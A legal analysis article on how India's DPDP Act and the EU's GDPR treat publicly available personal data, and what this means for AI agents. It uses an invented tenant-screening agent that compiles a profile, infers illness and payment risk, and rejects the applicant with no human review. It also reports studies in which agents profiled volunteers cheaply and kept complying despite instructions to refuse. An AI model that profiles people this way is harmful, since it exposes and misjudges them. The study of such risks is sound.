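# Publicly Available Personal Data: Legal Exemptions and Their Consequences for AI Agents

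## What counts as already public, and what AI agents do with it

Publicly available personal data is information about an identifiable person that anyone can lawfully access, such as a post on an open social media account, an entry in a court list or a staff photo on an employer's website. Many privacy laws relax their rules for such data or exempt it entirely, on the old reasoning that information already public cannot be kept private. These provisions vary, and lawmakers wrote most of them before AI agents were in common use. An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out steps such as searching, compiling information, sending messages or making decisions on someone's behalf. It can gather publicly available data about a person in minutes, draw conclusions from it and act on them.

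Four terms recur in nearly all of these laws. The European Union's *General provisions*, the opening chapter of its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives influential definitions of each. Personal data is any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. It need not be secret or intimate, and a number, location or online identifier can be enough to make someone identifiable. The data subject is the person the data is about. The controller is whoever decides why and how to use the data. If a company uses an AI agent to assess applicants, the company, not the software, will normally be the controller. Consent is a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous sign of agreement.

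The Government of India's *The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* (2023) calls the data subject the "data principal" and the controller the "data fiduciary". Consent under the Act covers only the data needed for the stated purpose. In one of its illustrations, a telemedicine app asks for a patient's medical details and her phone contacts. She agrees to both, but her consent to the use of her contacts is not valid. Consent rules like these depend on the controller and the person interacting at some point, if only through a pop-up. With public data they often never do, which is a practical reason for having special rules.

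### A tenant and a letting company's agent

An invented case makes the laws easier to compare. Meera applies to rent a flat. The letting company passes her name and application to an AI agent that screens its applicants. The agent searches the open web and finds:

(a) a public post in which Meera thanks a clinic for looking after her;

(b) a court's online listing of a dispute between her and a former landlord;

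(c) a post by a neighbour that names her and complains about noise;

(d) her profile photo.

The clinic post does not mention a diagnosis, and the listing gives only the parties and a date. The agent infers an illness from the clinic's speciality and a risk that she will pay her rent late from the listing, though the dispute might just as well have been about a deposit that the landlord kept. It writes a profile with her photo and a score, rejects her application and notifies her, without anyone at the company reading the profile first.

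### How personal data becomes public

One search turned up all four items, but they got online in different ways. Meera wrote the clinic post and uploaded the photo herself. The listing is online because a court publishes its business, whether or not the parties want it to. Parliamentary transcripts are published in much the same way, and an opinion piece from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, mentions both in connection with India. Meera had no say in the neighbour's post.

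It is easy to underrate how much personal data other people publish. In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) audited the public traces of consenting volunteers and found a large share of the facts on university and academic websites. A typical source is a university newsletter announcing scholarship winners. Such publishers mean no harm, so they see little reason to delete anything. When the researchers showed one group of participants their results, three quarters discovered information that someone had published without their consent, and all of them said it was out of their control.

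Some personal data is online only because of a leak or an accident. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) examines DataComp CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion image-and-text pairs for training AI models, gathered by web scraping, the automated collection of content from websites. The paper reports finding credit card and passport numbers in the collection and estimates that at least 136,000 of the images show people's résumés. It also distinguishes the person the data is about from the uploader, who may be a photographer's company or a stranger. In LAION-5B, an earlier dataset of the same type, someone found their own leaked medical records and asked for their removal. One of the dataset's makers answered that the hosting website was responsible. A leaked record is not lawfully public, but a scraper cannot easily distinguish it from a lawfully published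 one.

The meaning of "public" is also less settled than courts tend to assume. In *The Public Information Fallacy*, Hartzog (2019) reviews American law and finds no set definition. Sometimes the word means freely accessible, widely known, of interest to society, or designated as public by an authority, as official records are. Sometimes it means only "not private", which is circular if a court is using it to decide what is private.

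The outcome of a case can depend on whether the court asks who knew a fact or who could have accessed it. Oliver Sipple helped to stop an attempt on President Ford's life in 1975, and newspapers then revealed that he was gay, which his parents had not known. A California court rejected his privacy claim in 1984, largely because hundreds of people in several cities already knew. In 2008 a federal court in Maine considered only access, and held that a woman's decision to seek psychological help was not a private fact because she had mentioned it on an open MySpace page.

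Hartzog finds the "widely known" test more defensible than the "freely accessible" test. To call something freely accessible, a judge has to guess at the resources, motives and skills of an imaginary member of the public. AI agents undermine that guess because they give everyone the resources and much of the skill.

### Collecting, inferring, transforming and acting

Collecting means gathering statements that already exist, while inferring means producing a new statement about a person from data that does not contain it. *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) distinguishes the two by whether the model acts as a search engine or an inference engine. In its example of collecting, ChatGPT's deep research mode found the name of someone's pet cat in a comment in a web page's code. Pet names matter because people use them to recover passwords. The distinction is also useful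 because a collected fact has a source that somebody can correct or take down, while an inferred fact has no page of its own.

In practice agents alternate between the two. Chen and colleagues describe how one could identify the person behind an anonymous account. A user posts a screenshot of an acceptance email from a security conference, with the names blacked out, and calls it a "first paper". Another post praises the food near campus, and the platform displays the city, which has only one university. The conference publishes its accepted papers with authors and affiliations, so a first author from that university is probably the user. Each step is simple, but no single source identifies the user.

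*Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025) describes a more elaborate system, which splits the job among specialised agents because handing a model all of a person's online activity and asking for a profile worked badly. A "strategist" directs a "retriever" to fetch a batch of posts, other agents analyse the batch and refine the profile, and the strategist decides whether another round is necessary.

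Transforming means making something new out of the data, such as a summary, a score or an altered picture. Meera's scored profile is a transformation in text, and image generators can transform her photo. Acting means taking a step that reaches the person or changes their situation, such as sending a message, refusing something or reporting them to somebody else. The GDPR's definition of "processing" covers much of this, since it includes collection, retrieval, alteration, combination and use. The regulation also has a narrower term, "profiling", for automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate things such as someone's health, economic situation, reliability or behaviour.

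Public sources can make an agent's actions better as well as more intrusive. ITIF's *How Rules for Publicly Available Data Are Shaping the Future of AI*, a 2026 briefing from a Washington think tank that favors open access to such data, argues that agents need outside references to check claims and verify their own outputs. A letting agent that could consult the full court record, for example, might learn that Meera had won.

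### Practical obscurity

Information can be public and still be hard to find. Practical obscurity is the protection that this difficulty has given to scattered or buried information. The term owes its standing to a 1989 U.S. Supreme Court decision on FBI "rap sheets", which list a person's arrests, charges, convictions and sentences. The FBI held them on more than 24 million people. A television correspondent and a press freedom group asked for any matters of public record in the sheet of Charles Medico, whose family company had alleged links to organised crime. They could fairly argue that there was nothing left to protect, since each arrest or conviction was already on file in some courthouse.

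The Court refused them. It saw a "vast difference" between records that someone might find after a diligent search of courthouses, county archives and police stations across the country and a computerised summary in one place. It also noted that 47 of the 50 states restricted access to such summaries even though the individual events were public. On this view, a compilation affects privacy more than its separate parts do. The ruling itself, however, concerned only what a government agency must disclose under the Freedom of Information Act, and it did not forbid anyone to search the scattered records.

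Chen and colleagues show how little effort that search now takes. Their agent, IcebergExplorer, starts from a name and an affiliation. It writes search queries, scores the results for relevance and novelty, opens the promising pages and extracts text, images and links. It then checks that each page is about the right person, adds or corrects entries in the file, looks for gaps and searches again.

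Running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the agent gathered about 96 facts on each of 30 computer scientists who had agreed to take part, with 93% accuracy and for under $3 a person. Human experts found about 15 facts each, all of them correct. The agent took 21 minutes and the experts 18. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, the agent took five minutes and found 70 facts, but it refused nearly a third of the requests. Since nobody has to do the search by hand, a company can run it on every applicant instead of only the ones it has doubts about.

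The researchers then repeated the audit on 30 volunteers of varied ages and occupations, who checked their own files. The agent found an average of 68 facts per volunteer in six minutes, and the volunteers confirmed 92% as correct. One volunteer had posted from cafés around a workplace in one city, from another city at weekends, and from expensive restaurants in both. From these posts the agent worked out the weekly commute, the location of the family home and an estimate of disposable income, all of which the volunteer confirmed. The Court's point about compilations applies here, but the agent also drew inferences from what it compiled.

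The samples are small. Half of the participants were scholars, who leave more traces than most people, so the researchers treat their figures as a likely upper bound. There is also little to compare the figures with. Mireshghallah and Li sorted 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from leading conferences between 2016 and 2025, and only 0.2% dealt with the aggregation of public facts. The error rate matters as much as the number of facts found. An accuracy of 93% on 96 facts still means six or seven false statements about each person, and GPT-4.1 made about twenty in the first trial, while the experts made none.

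Obscurity seems hard to restore. Even when Chen and colleagues instructed the models to refuse privacy-invading tasks, the models still complied at almost every stage of the search. The researchers also planted text in web pages to mislead the agent, as a worried person might on a homepage, but this worked at most 0.23% of the time. Removing hidden location data from photos or leaving full names out of announcements might help more, but publishers decide whether to do that.

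Whether the loss matters is a separate question. ITIF notes that photography and search engines raised similar fears and that society adapted. Public opinion seems mixed. In a survey of 60 people by Chen and colleagues, respondents rated compiled profiles as a more serious invasion of privacy than single inferences, but disagreed over whether looking into public information is an invasion at all. The researchers explain this with contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory that privacy is preserved as long as information flows according to the norms of the context it came from.

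### Three legal techniques

Lawmakers have dealt with public data in broadly three ways. One is a scope exclusion, which takes the data out of the privacy law altogether. India's Act, for instance, does not apply to personal data that the person has made public or that someone else publishes under a legal obligation. When such an exclusion covers a piece of data, none of that law's protections apply, including consent, notice, the duty to keep the data accurate and the right to have it erased.

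A consent exception removes only the need to get consent. The law's other duties still apply, so depending on the country, the controller may still need a reasonable purpose and may have to keep the data secure and tell people what it holds on them.

The remaining approach is to have no general exemption and to treat the fact that data is public as one factor among several. The GDPR largely works this way. A controller without consent can rely on legitimate interest, which allows a use if it is necessary for a real interest and the person's rights do not outweigh that interest. If the person posted the data openly, her rights may weigh less, but they still count.

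Each technique has a different weakness. A scope exclusion depends entirely on how "public" is defined, and Hartzog could not find a definition, so the rule is less certain than it looks. If a post only just counts as public, its author loses all of the law's protection. A consent exception depends on the same definition, but the author loses less protection. Balancing avoids an all-or-nothing result but is less predictable, and ITIF complains that it leaves developers unsure whether large-scale scraping is lawful. *The Great Scrape*, a *California Law Review* article, argues nearly the opposite, that scrapers have escaped a reckoning with privacy law by acting as though they were free to take anything publicly available.

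If the illness in Meera's profile is a mistake, a scope exclusion that covered the whole profile would leave her no right under the privacy law to see or correct it. Under a consent exception she might have both rights, and under a balancing rule she could also contest the collection itself. But only the clinic post was public, and the agent inferred the illness from it. The wording of a rule about public data does not settle the status of such inferences.

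## India: public data left outside the law

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023 excludes some public data from its scope. Under section 3(c)(ii), the Act does not apply to "personal data that is made or caused to be made ..." by the data principal (the person the data is about) or by anyone whom an Indian law obliges to publish it, such as a registry that has to keep its register open. Other publicly available personal data stays under the Act, however easy it is to find.

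The Government of India text illustrates the exemption only for data that people publish themselves. In its example, X makes her personal data publicly available on social media while blogging her views, and "In such case, the provisions of this Act shall not apply." The illustration sets no conditions on who collects the data, how much they collect or why. It is also an easy case, since people who blog their views usually want readers.

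### What the exclusion switches off

A company that holds only excluded data about a person can ignore:

- the requirement to have her consent or one of the "certain legitimate uses" listed in section 7;
- the notice that must accompany a request for consent (section 5);
- the duty to ensure that data is complete, accurate and consistent if it is likely to feed a decision that affects her (section 8(3));
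- the duties to keep data secure, report breaches and erase data that has served its purpose (the rest of section 8);
- the special protection for children's data (section 9);
- her rights to see, correct and erase the data and to have a grievance heard (sections 11 to 13).

A complaint to the Data Protection Board, which is to enforce the Act, would also fail because there is no breach.

The Act's other exemptions are more limited. Section 17(1) lifts most duties when someone needs the data to enforce a legal claim, investigate an offence or trace the assets of a person who has defaulted on a loan from a financial institution. Whoever uses the data must still protect it against breaches and answer for what their contractors do with it. A company with a million scraped profiles has neither duty under the Act if the people in them published everything themselves.

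The exclusion applies however sensitive the data is. The GDPR has stricter rules for special category data, such as data on health or politics, but India's Act has no such category, so it treats a public post about a diagnosis the same as one about a football match. The exclusion also has no exception for children. Section 9 forbids companies from tracking children or directing advertising at them, but it doesn't cover a 14-year-old's public posts. The Act also defines a child's "data principal" to include the parents, so on a literal reading, a mother who posts her son's photo publicly removes it from the Act. A court could avoid this result by stressing that the data principal must be the person to whom the data "relates", which suggests the child alone.

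### How public data left the Act

Earlier drafts kept public data inside the law. The Personal Data Protection Bill, 2019 listed the processing of publicly available personal data among the "reasonable purposes" for which a new regulator could waive the consent requirement. The regulator would have had to consider the company's interest, any public interest, the effect on the person's rights and the person's reasonable expectations given the context. It could also have required safeguards.

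The government withdrew the bill in August 2022 and published a much shorter draft that November. The new draft would have deemed people to have consented to certain uses of their data in the public interest, including the processing of public data. Companies would no longer have needed the regulator's approval, but they would still have had to keep the data secure and, if they used it to make decisions, accurate.

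The 2023 Act replaced deemed consent with "certain legitimate uses" (KPMG, 2023). Public data is not on that list, because section 3 excludes it from the law altogether. *Publicly Available Data under the DPDP Act*, a law review article by Darugar and Rajkotwala, finds no reason for the exclusion in the statute. Nobody can ask every blogger for consent before quoting her, but the 2022 draft had already solved that problem by deeming consent to be given. The difficulty of obtaining consent does not explain why the 2023 Act also relieved companies of duties such as security and accuracy.

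### Who made it public, and for how long

A blogger clearly makes her own data public, but many social media accounts are public by default and their users never looked at the settings. Darugar and Rajkotwala doubt that a default reflects meaningful choice and want the test to be whether the person chose to make the data public. The opposing argument is that the user did post, anyone could see the post, and "caused to be made" is broad enough to include someone who left the settings alone.

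The NALSAR Tech Law Forum, an Indian law school's blog, points out that the Act does not define "cause". It might require a deliberate act, or a passive role might be enough. A passive test would be very broad, since a man who gives a speech at a wedding has in some sense caused the guests' videos of it. Because the person loses every protection in the Act, requiring a deliberate act seems better to me in principle, but it would be hard to apply because a scraper can detect only that a profile is open, not whether its owner chose that. The European Data Protection Board's guidelines count default settings as one factor among several. The meaning of "cause" will matter for products such as Meta's Muse Image, which makes new images from public photos.

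The clearest limit on the exclusion is that it does not cover posts by other people. If a neighbour names Meera online, Meera has not published anything, and no law requires the neighbour to publish the information. The neighbour may benefit from a separate exemption for personal or domestic use, but a company that collects the post cannot rely on that exemption. Reposts are less clear. If a friend copies something that Meera posted openly, she still made that information public. If she sent it to forty contacts and one of them posted it, she did not make it public herself, and whether she "caused" it to become public is unclear because that word is undefined.

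The legal-duty limb is also narrower than it looks, because it covers only data that someone is legally obliged to publish. If a public body posts a list of names for convenience, the Act still applies to the list. Darugar and Rajkotwala and the IAPP piece both treat court records and parliamentary debates as likely to fall outside the Act, without tracing the duty to publish in each case. The Act may also shrink this limb over time by reducing the number of records that officials have to disclose. Section 44(3) amends India's Right to Information Act so that officials can withhold information simply because it is personal. Previously, they weighed privacy against the public interest before withholding it.

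The phrase "is made" publicly available leaves it unclear whether deleting a post restores the Act's protection. The phrase might cover any data that someone once published, in which case an hour online is enough to lose protection permanently. Or it might cover data only while it remains public, so that the Act applies again once the post comes down. The second reading would give deletion some legal effect, as most people presumably expect, but it would also make a scraper's lawful copy unlawful without the scraper knowing. Darugar and Rajkotwala ask for guidance that would prevent brief or accidental exposure from ending protection permanently.

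### Mixed datasets and inferences

Few AI systems use excluded data alone. Darugar and Rajkotwala call a process that combines excluded and protected data a "hybrid workflow". In their view, the Act still governs the protected data, and a company cannot escape it by pointing out that other inputs were public. They call this "re-entry" but concede that the term is a description, not a settled doctrine.

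The approach works only if the company knows where each item came from. Developers who train a language model on billions of web pages can rarely tell who published a particular sentence about someone. A letting company whose agent compiles a file on one applicant can trace each item, because the agent opens the pages one by one and could log who posted what. Re-entry is therefore easier to apply to the agent than to the model it runs on.

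Inferences are the hardest case, and the wording supports at least three answers:

1. **The exclusion covers them.** Section 3(c)(ii) puts public data beyond the Act, and drawing a conclusion from data is a way of using it. The blogger illustration has no limit on use. Darugar and Rajkotwala appear to accept this much, since they write that the Act does not limit inference once the exclusion applies.
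2. **The Act covers them.** The exclusion describes data by who published it, and nobody published the inference. "Meera is ill" is personal data, and she never posted it.
3. **The Act never reached them.** Section 3(a) applies the Act to processing in India where the personal data "is collected" in digital form or digitised later. An agent produces an inference and does not collect it.

I think the second reading fits best. The first has to stretch "made publicly available" to cover a statement that has never been public. The third would also exempt inferences drawn from confidential data, such as a bank's guess about a customer's health, and it is hard to believe that Parliament intended that. But under the second reading, a company would need consent or a legitimate use for almost any conclusion about a person. It could read her blog freely and yet break the law by noting that she seems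 to be a conservative. A court might decide that this leaves too little of the exclusion and try to separate restating a post from inferring something new. That distinction could be hard to draw, since restating that someone thanked a cancer clinic comes close to saying that she has cancer.

### The research exemption forbids what the exclusion allows

Section 17(2)(b), by contrast, exempts processing necessary for research, archiving or statistics only if nobody uses the data "to take any decision specific to a Data Principal" and the processing meets standards set by the government. Parliament evidently saw that data that is harmless in a statistic can cause harm when used in a decision about one person.

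The public data exclusion has no such condition, so it is less strict than the research exemption, even though research serves a socially useful purpose. A university that studies rent arrears using tenants' non-public records can rely on the research exemption only if it makes no decision about any individual tenant. A letting company can reject individual tenants based on their own public posts, and the Act does not cover its use of those posts.

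Darugar and Rajkotwala read "decision" functionally, so they think a system that scores or ranks people falls outside the research exemption even if a human formally decides, particularly where its developer intended or could foresee that use. They also doubt that training a commercial language model counts as research, since developers build such models for reuse in products and cannot easily remove a person's data afterwards. The counterargument is that training is not itself a decision about anyone and that the exemption does not exclude commercial work, though they accept the second point. The dispute concerns only protected data, because developers do not need an exemption to train on data the law excludes.

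### What the government told Parliament

Ministers have described the law differently. In August 2024 Jitin Prasada, a junior minister at the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), told the upper house that the 2023 Act, including its consent requirement, covers the scraping of public user data. On 7 February 2025 a member asked how the government prevents social media companies from misusing such data to train AI. Prasada's written reply, MeitY's *Web Scraping for Training AI Models* (2025), states that the Act obliges organisations that process personal data, "including web scraping of publicly available user data", to obtain consent for specified purposes. Penalties for breaches can reach ₹250 crore (2.5 billion rupees). The reply does not mention section 3(c)(ii).

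The reply is partly defensible, because a scraper does need consent or a legitimate use for what users post about other people. But the reply does not limit itself to such posts, and a blogger's own posts are the most obvious example of public user data. The reply also relies on the Information Technology Act, 2000, which penalises unauthorised access to computer systems. According to the IAPP piece, this does not address the scraping of pages that anyone may open. The piece also raises the question of how a scraper could give every person an itemised notice.

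A court would almost certainly follow the statute over the minister's account, because a statement made after Parliament passed the Act cannot change its text. Companies may still be wary of ignoring the ministry that writes the rules. The IAPP piece describes a research collective that wanted to build a multilingual question-answering model from openly available parliamentary debates, official statements and recorded lectures, but could not be sure that this was lawful. The piece proposes that the government define "public", require AI developers to disclose the categories of data they train on, and temporarily relieve startups and researchers of some duties.

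In 2025 the Internet and Mobile Association of India (IAMAI), an industry body, also requested an amendment on public data, although some companies dissented. A company would have little use for an amendment if it trusted section 3(c)(ii) to cover everything it scraped. The request makes more sense for data that the exclusion misses, such as posts by third parties, or for anyone who believes the minister's statement.

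The government can clarify the Act when it chooses to. India Briefing's *DPDP Order 2026 Clarifies Consent and Data Audit Requirements in India* (2026) reports an order clarifying the requirements for data audits and for consent involving children and people with disabilities.

### The constitutional argument

In *Justice K.S. Puttaswamy v. Union of India* (2017), nine Supreme Court judges unanimously held that privacy is a fundamental right. Darugar and Rajkotwala read the judgment to mean that people keep a privacy interest in accessible information about them, and that harm comes from how others process and combine information as well as from exposure. A law that removes every safeguard from public data, at any scale and for any purpose, therefore looks disproportionate.

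Unless the Supreme Court strikes section 3(c)(ii) down or reads it down, courts and regulators have to apply it and can at most interpret it narrowly. Constitutional limits also apply mainly to the state. A police force that used an agent to profile protesters from their public posts would face a *Puttaswamy* challenge even though the Act did not apply. A letting company would be harder to challenge. In *Kaushal Kishor* (2023), a majority of the Court held that people can enforce some fundamental rights against private parties, including the right to life and liberty on which privacy rests, but it is far from clear how a rejected tenant would use that ruling.

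*R. Rajagopal v. State of Tamil Nadu* (1994) also weakens the argument for data under the legal-duty limb, because the Court held that the right to privacy generally does not protect a matter once it is on public record, court records included. If the Court struck out the exclusion, the consent rules would apply to every politician's speech and every public post. That would conflict with freedom of expression, so reading the provision narrowly seems the more realistic aim.

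Free expression is central to the cases now before the Supreme Court. Fox Mandal's *SC Hears Petitions Challenging DPDP Act Provisions Diluting the RTI*, a law firm's summary, covers petitions that the Court heard on 7 August 2026. The lead petition challenges the DPDP Act's amendment to the Right to Information Act, its exemptions in section 17(2) and several government powers. Others object that the DPDP Act has no exemption for journalism. In February 2026 the Court declined to suspend the law and said the issues deserved a larger bench.

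A news publishers' association with 21 members has since filed its own petition. It argues that reporters often have to use personal information without first telling the person concerned, as Kumar (2026) explains in *DPDP Act faces questions over its impact on press freedom*. The Court asked the government to respond and listed the case with the earlier ones for 17 November, according to Deccan Chronicle's *SC Notice to Centre on Plea Challenging Data Protection Law* (2026).

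None of the petitions in Fox Mandal's summary targets section 3(c)(ii), the exclusion for public data. The journalists complain that the Act covers too much, and the exclusion helps them a little because it lets them quote what a minister posted, though not what somebody leaked about him. If the lead petitioner won in full on section 17(2), the research exemption and its bar on decisions about individuals would be struck down, but the public data exclusion, which has no conditions, would remain.

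### A law without a regulator

Most of the Act has yet to take effect. MeitY's *The Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025* (2025) are dated 13 November 2025, and Mondaq, a legal news site, reproduces the clause that delays most of the substantive rules for eighteen months after publication. Sharma, in *The $1 trillion digital ambition hits its regulatory clock*, gives the resulting date as 13 May 2027. The Takshashila Institution (2026), an Indian think tank, reported that in January 2026 the ministry proposed bringing some provisions forward, including the section 17(2) exemptions. At the end of October, Kumar still gave the delay for the main duties as eighteen months. In November 2026, on schedule, companies became able to register as consent managers, which run platforms for giving and withdrawing consent, according to IANS's *Personal data protection* (2026).

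The ministry invited applications for a chairperson and four members of the Data Protection Board in May 2026, but had not filled the posts by 14 November, according to Hindustan Times' *Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members* (2026). The delay matters for the open questions above because Darugar and Rajkotwala look to the Board to define "made publicly available". But the Board may be the wrong body to do this, because the Act empowers it to inquire into breaches, impose penalties and direct particular organisations, and does not list general guidance among its functions. A definition is more likely to come from an amendment, or from the Board's decisions and the appeals against them, which would take years.

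### Meera under the Indian Act

Suppose Meera applies for her flat in India after May 2027. The company needs no separate consent to use the details in her application. In one of the Act's illustrations, which is very close to her case, a woman asks a broker to help her find a rented home, and the broker may use what she sent for that purpose until she says she no longer needs help. This covers only what Meera handed over, so the four items the agent found elsewhere need separate analysis.

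(a) The clinic post falls under the self-publication limb, so the Act does not protect it, even though it touches on health.

The court listing is outside the Act if a law obliges the court to publish it, as commentators assume one does. If the court publishes it only by custom, the Act protects the listing.

(c) The neighbour's post is protected. The company needs consent or one of the legitimate uses in section 7, and none of them fits. Employers can use personal data to protect themselves from loss, but landlords have no equivalent. The company could ask for consent on its application form, but that consent would be valid only if the post were necessary for letting the flat, and a neighbour's complaint about noise is hardly necessary for that.

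(d) The profile photo is outside the Act if Meera chose to make it public. If the platform shows every user's photo to everyone, it is less clear that she chose this.

The agent may therefore collect the clinic post, and probably the listing and the photo, but not the neighbour's post. Whether it may infer an illness depends on which of the three readings a court adopts. If the Act covers inferences, the company has no lawful ground for this one. It has also breached the accuracy duty in section 8(3), because it based a decision on a guess from a clinic's speciality. The guess about late rent has the same problem, and the listing behind it was incomplete because it did not show who won.

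The profile transforms a mix of regulated and exempt data. On Darugar and Rajkotwala's approach, the Act governs the application details, the neighbour's post and, on the better reading, the inferences, while the clinic post and the photo remain free to use. Cropping or editing the photo would not change that unless the result showed something new about her.

When the agent rejects her, the Act gives Meera no right to an explanation or a human decision. She might be able to see the profile. If she has consented to a company processing her data, section 11 entitles her to a summary of the personal data it is processing, and voluntarily sending in an application counts as consent for this purpose. The right to correction in section 12 is narrower and covers only data she agreed to have processed. She could therefore learn that the company had recorded an illness but have no right to make it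 correct the entry. She could complain to the company and then to the Board that the entry was unlawful. But if the government had notified the company as an exempt startup under section 17(3), neither the accuracy duty nor the right to the summary would apply.

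## The European Union: public data stays protected

The GDPR has no counterpart to India's public data exclusion. Personal data remains personal data after somebody publishes it, and a company that copies it from an open page takes on a controller's duties. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on published data in 2008, under the directive that the GDPR later replaced. Satamedia, a Finnish company, ran a service that let users get a person's tax details by texting that person's name. The details came from records that Finnish tax offices open to the public, and a newspaper had already printed them. The Court held that data protection law still applied, partly because states could otherwise remove the protection simply by publishing the data.

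Public availability can still help a controller in the balancing test that can justify using personal data without consent, and it can open an exception to the ban on using sensitive data. Most of the guidance on how this works for AI comes from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators. In December 2024 it adopted Opinion 28/2024, on AI models in general. *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* followed on 7 July 2026, as a draft for public consultation. Neither document binds a court, but the regulators who wrote them also handle complaints.

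### What a scraper has to do

A controller needs one of six legal bases before it collects personal data. For scraping, the realistic candidates are consent and legitimate interest, and the EDPB thinks consent will rarely work because a scraper has no contact with the people concerned. In its view, posting on a page that anyone can open does not amount to consent to scraping for a particular purpose. Neither does the absence of a robots.txt file, which websites use to tell automated visitors which pages to leave alone. The second point seems right, since the website's operator writes the file, and the GDPR requires consent from the person the data is about.

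Article 14 also requires a controller that gets personal data from somewhere other than the person to tell her who it is, why it wants the data, what kinds of data it holds and where the data came from, including whether the source was public. It must normally do this within a month. The article makes an exception where informing people is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, and developers who scrape billions of pages naturally look to this exception. The EDPB warns that controllers should not rely on it routinely unless they work on archives, research or statistics. They have to weigh the effort of informing people against the effect on people of not knowing, taking into account how many people there are, how old the data is and what safeguards apply.

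Two of the EDPB's examples show how the duty to inform people varies. In the first, a developer collects posts going back 20 years from social media and forums, without direct identifiers, about thousands or millions of people. The developer may publish a notice on its website instead of contacting each person. In the second, a developer fine-tunes a model on two years of discussion among 5,000 people in a closed group, with their full names and email addresses, and must contact them individually.

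A developer that uses the exception must still publish a notice that names its sources as fully as it can and describes its crawler. The EDPB also recommends a searchable list of the scraped domains. However, few people will look for a notice from a company they have never heard of. The exception also gives developers an incentive to scrape more people's data, because the more people are affected, the easier it becomes to argue that telling them would be disproportionate. The EDPB partly offsets this incentive in its first example, in which the developer also leaves out pages on which people are directly identifiable.

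Data minimisation means collecting only the data needed for the purpose. It does not rule out training on very large datasets, but the EDPB expects developers to plan before they scrape. They should consider synthetic data, set precise collection criteria and skip sites that minors mainly use. They should also leave out websites whose owners clearly object to scraping, whether through robots.txt or through a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep automated visitors out. After scraping, they should filter out items with a recognisable format, such as phone numbers, and anonymise or pseudonymise the rest where feasible. The duty of accuracy also applies, including to what the finished model produces about people.

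Article 21 lets people object, for reasons relating to their own situation, to any use of their data that rests on legitimate interest. The controller then has to stop unless it can show compelling reasons to continue. This is hard to apply to a trained model because, as the EDPB concedes, developers cannot easily delete personal data from it. The EDPB therefore suggests letting people opt out before their data is collected, without giving reasons. Under Opinion 28/2024, a developer that claims its model is anonymous, and so outside these rules, has to show that the likelihood of anyone extracting personal data from it is insignificant.

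### The legitimate interest test

Legitimate interest has three conditions, and a controller must satisfy all of them.

A **legitimate interest** must be lawful, clearly stated and real, not speculative. A commercial interest may qualify, as the Court of Justice accepted in a 2024 case about a Dutch tennis federation that had sold its members' details to sponsors. The EDPB gives a chatbot that assists users and a system that detects fraud as examples. A developer that does not yet know what its general-purpose model will do can instead describe its objective, for instance as commercial or scientific. Few developers will fail to meet these conditions.

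The **necessity** condition requires that the use serve the interest and that no less intrusive method be equally effective. In the tennis case, the Court pointed out that the federation could have asked its members first. For scraping, the EDPB suggests narrower collection criteria, pseudonymised data or synthetic data. Because the alternative must be equally effective, a developer can nearly always argue that less data makes a worse model, and a regulator would need technical evidence to contradict this. The condition is much stricter for a company that wants to know one thing about one person, because it can usually ask that person.

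The controller's interest must be balanced against the person's interests and rights, which must not override it. The EDPB counts several interests in the person's favor, such as control over their data and freedom to speak without feeling watched. It is particularly worried about people who post anonymously, since someone could use a model to identify them, especially one connected to a web search tool. More private data weighs more heavily, including location and financial data, even though these are not special category data.

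In a 2011 Spanish case, the Court held that using data from non-public sources intrudes more seriously on a person than using data that is already public. The EDPB treats the effect of publicity as a question of what people can reasonably expect. As a rule of thumb, people who have themselves made data visible to everyone are more likely to expect others to use it. But they do not expect every use by every controller, and what they can reasonably expect can also depend on the type of site, their age and the site's own restrictions.

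The EDPB's fourth and fifth examples show how much a site's restrictions can matter. In both, a person uploads data to a content-sharing platform. The first platform is freely accessible, does not prohibit scraping and tells its users that scraping could happen, so they can reasonably expect developers to train on what they upload. The second uses robots.txt and a CAPTCHA and states that it does not allow AI training on its users' data, so its users cannot reasonably expect this. The absence of robots.txt is therefore not consent, but it can contribute to an expectation of training, which makes consent less necessary. A user's protection thus depends on decisions the platform makes, often for its own commercial reasons.

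The sixth and seventh examples are about safeguards. A company that collects public voice recordings to build a voice generator, and does nothing to prevent misuse, cannot rely on legitimate interest at all. By contrast, the balancing test "may generally be considered as met" by a developer of a text system that:

- uses only freely accessible sources, where the people concerned have manifestly made the content public themselves;
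- leaves out copyright material whose owners have objected;
- limits how much the model memorises and repeats;
- restricts problematic outputs;
- helps people exercise their rights and names its sources.

The first item is the hardest to meet because developers can rarely tell, here as in India, whether each person wrote the information about herself. Almost no developer could therefore assemble, at the scale of the open web, the kind of dataset that most clearly passes under the draft, although one that works with a few selected sources might come close.

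If the balancing test goes against a developer, the developer can add mitigating measures and repeat the test, but measures that the GDPR already requires do not count. The EDPB suggests not collecting anything behind a login. It also suggests excluding some openly accessible data when people are not reasonably aware that anyone can reach it, such as names and addresses in online directories. The regulators come close to protecting practical obscurity, because they treat people's unawareness that their data is exposed as a reason not to collect it.

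### Sensitive data and the conclusions drawn from it

Article 9 prohibits the use of special category data unless one of its exceptions applies, and the controller also needs an ordinary legal basis. One exception covers data "manifestly made public by the data subject". It is the GDPR's closest equivalent to India's exemption for self-published data, and the Court of Justice has interpreted it narrowly.

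The leading ruling is *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023). Germany's competition authority had ordered Meta to stop combining users' Facebook data with data about their activity on other websites and apps unless they consented. Visiting some of those sites, such as dating services, reveals sensitive information about the user. The Court held that a visit alone does not make any of this information public. Information that a user enters on such a site, or reveals by pressing a "like" button, becomes public only if the user has explicitly chosen, through settings and with full knowledge of the facts, to let an unlimited number of people see it. An account that is open only because its owner never changed the default would probably fail this test. Indian commentators are still debating how to treat such accounts.

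In *Schrems v Meta* (2024), the Court limited the exception to the data a person has disclosed. Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, had mentioned his sexual orientation at a public panel discussion. The Court held that even if this made the fact public, Meta could not use other data about his sexual orientation, obtained from partners' websites and apps, to personalise his advertising.

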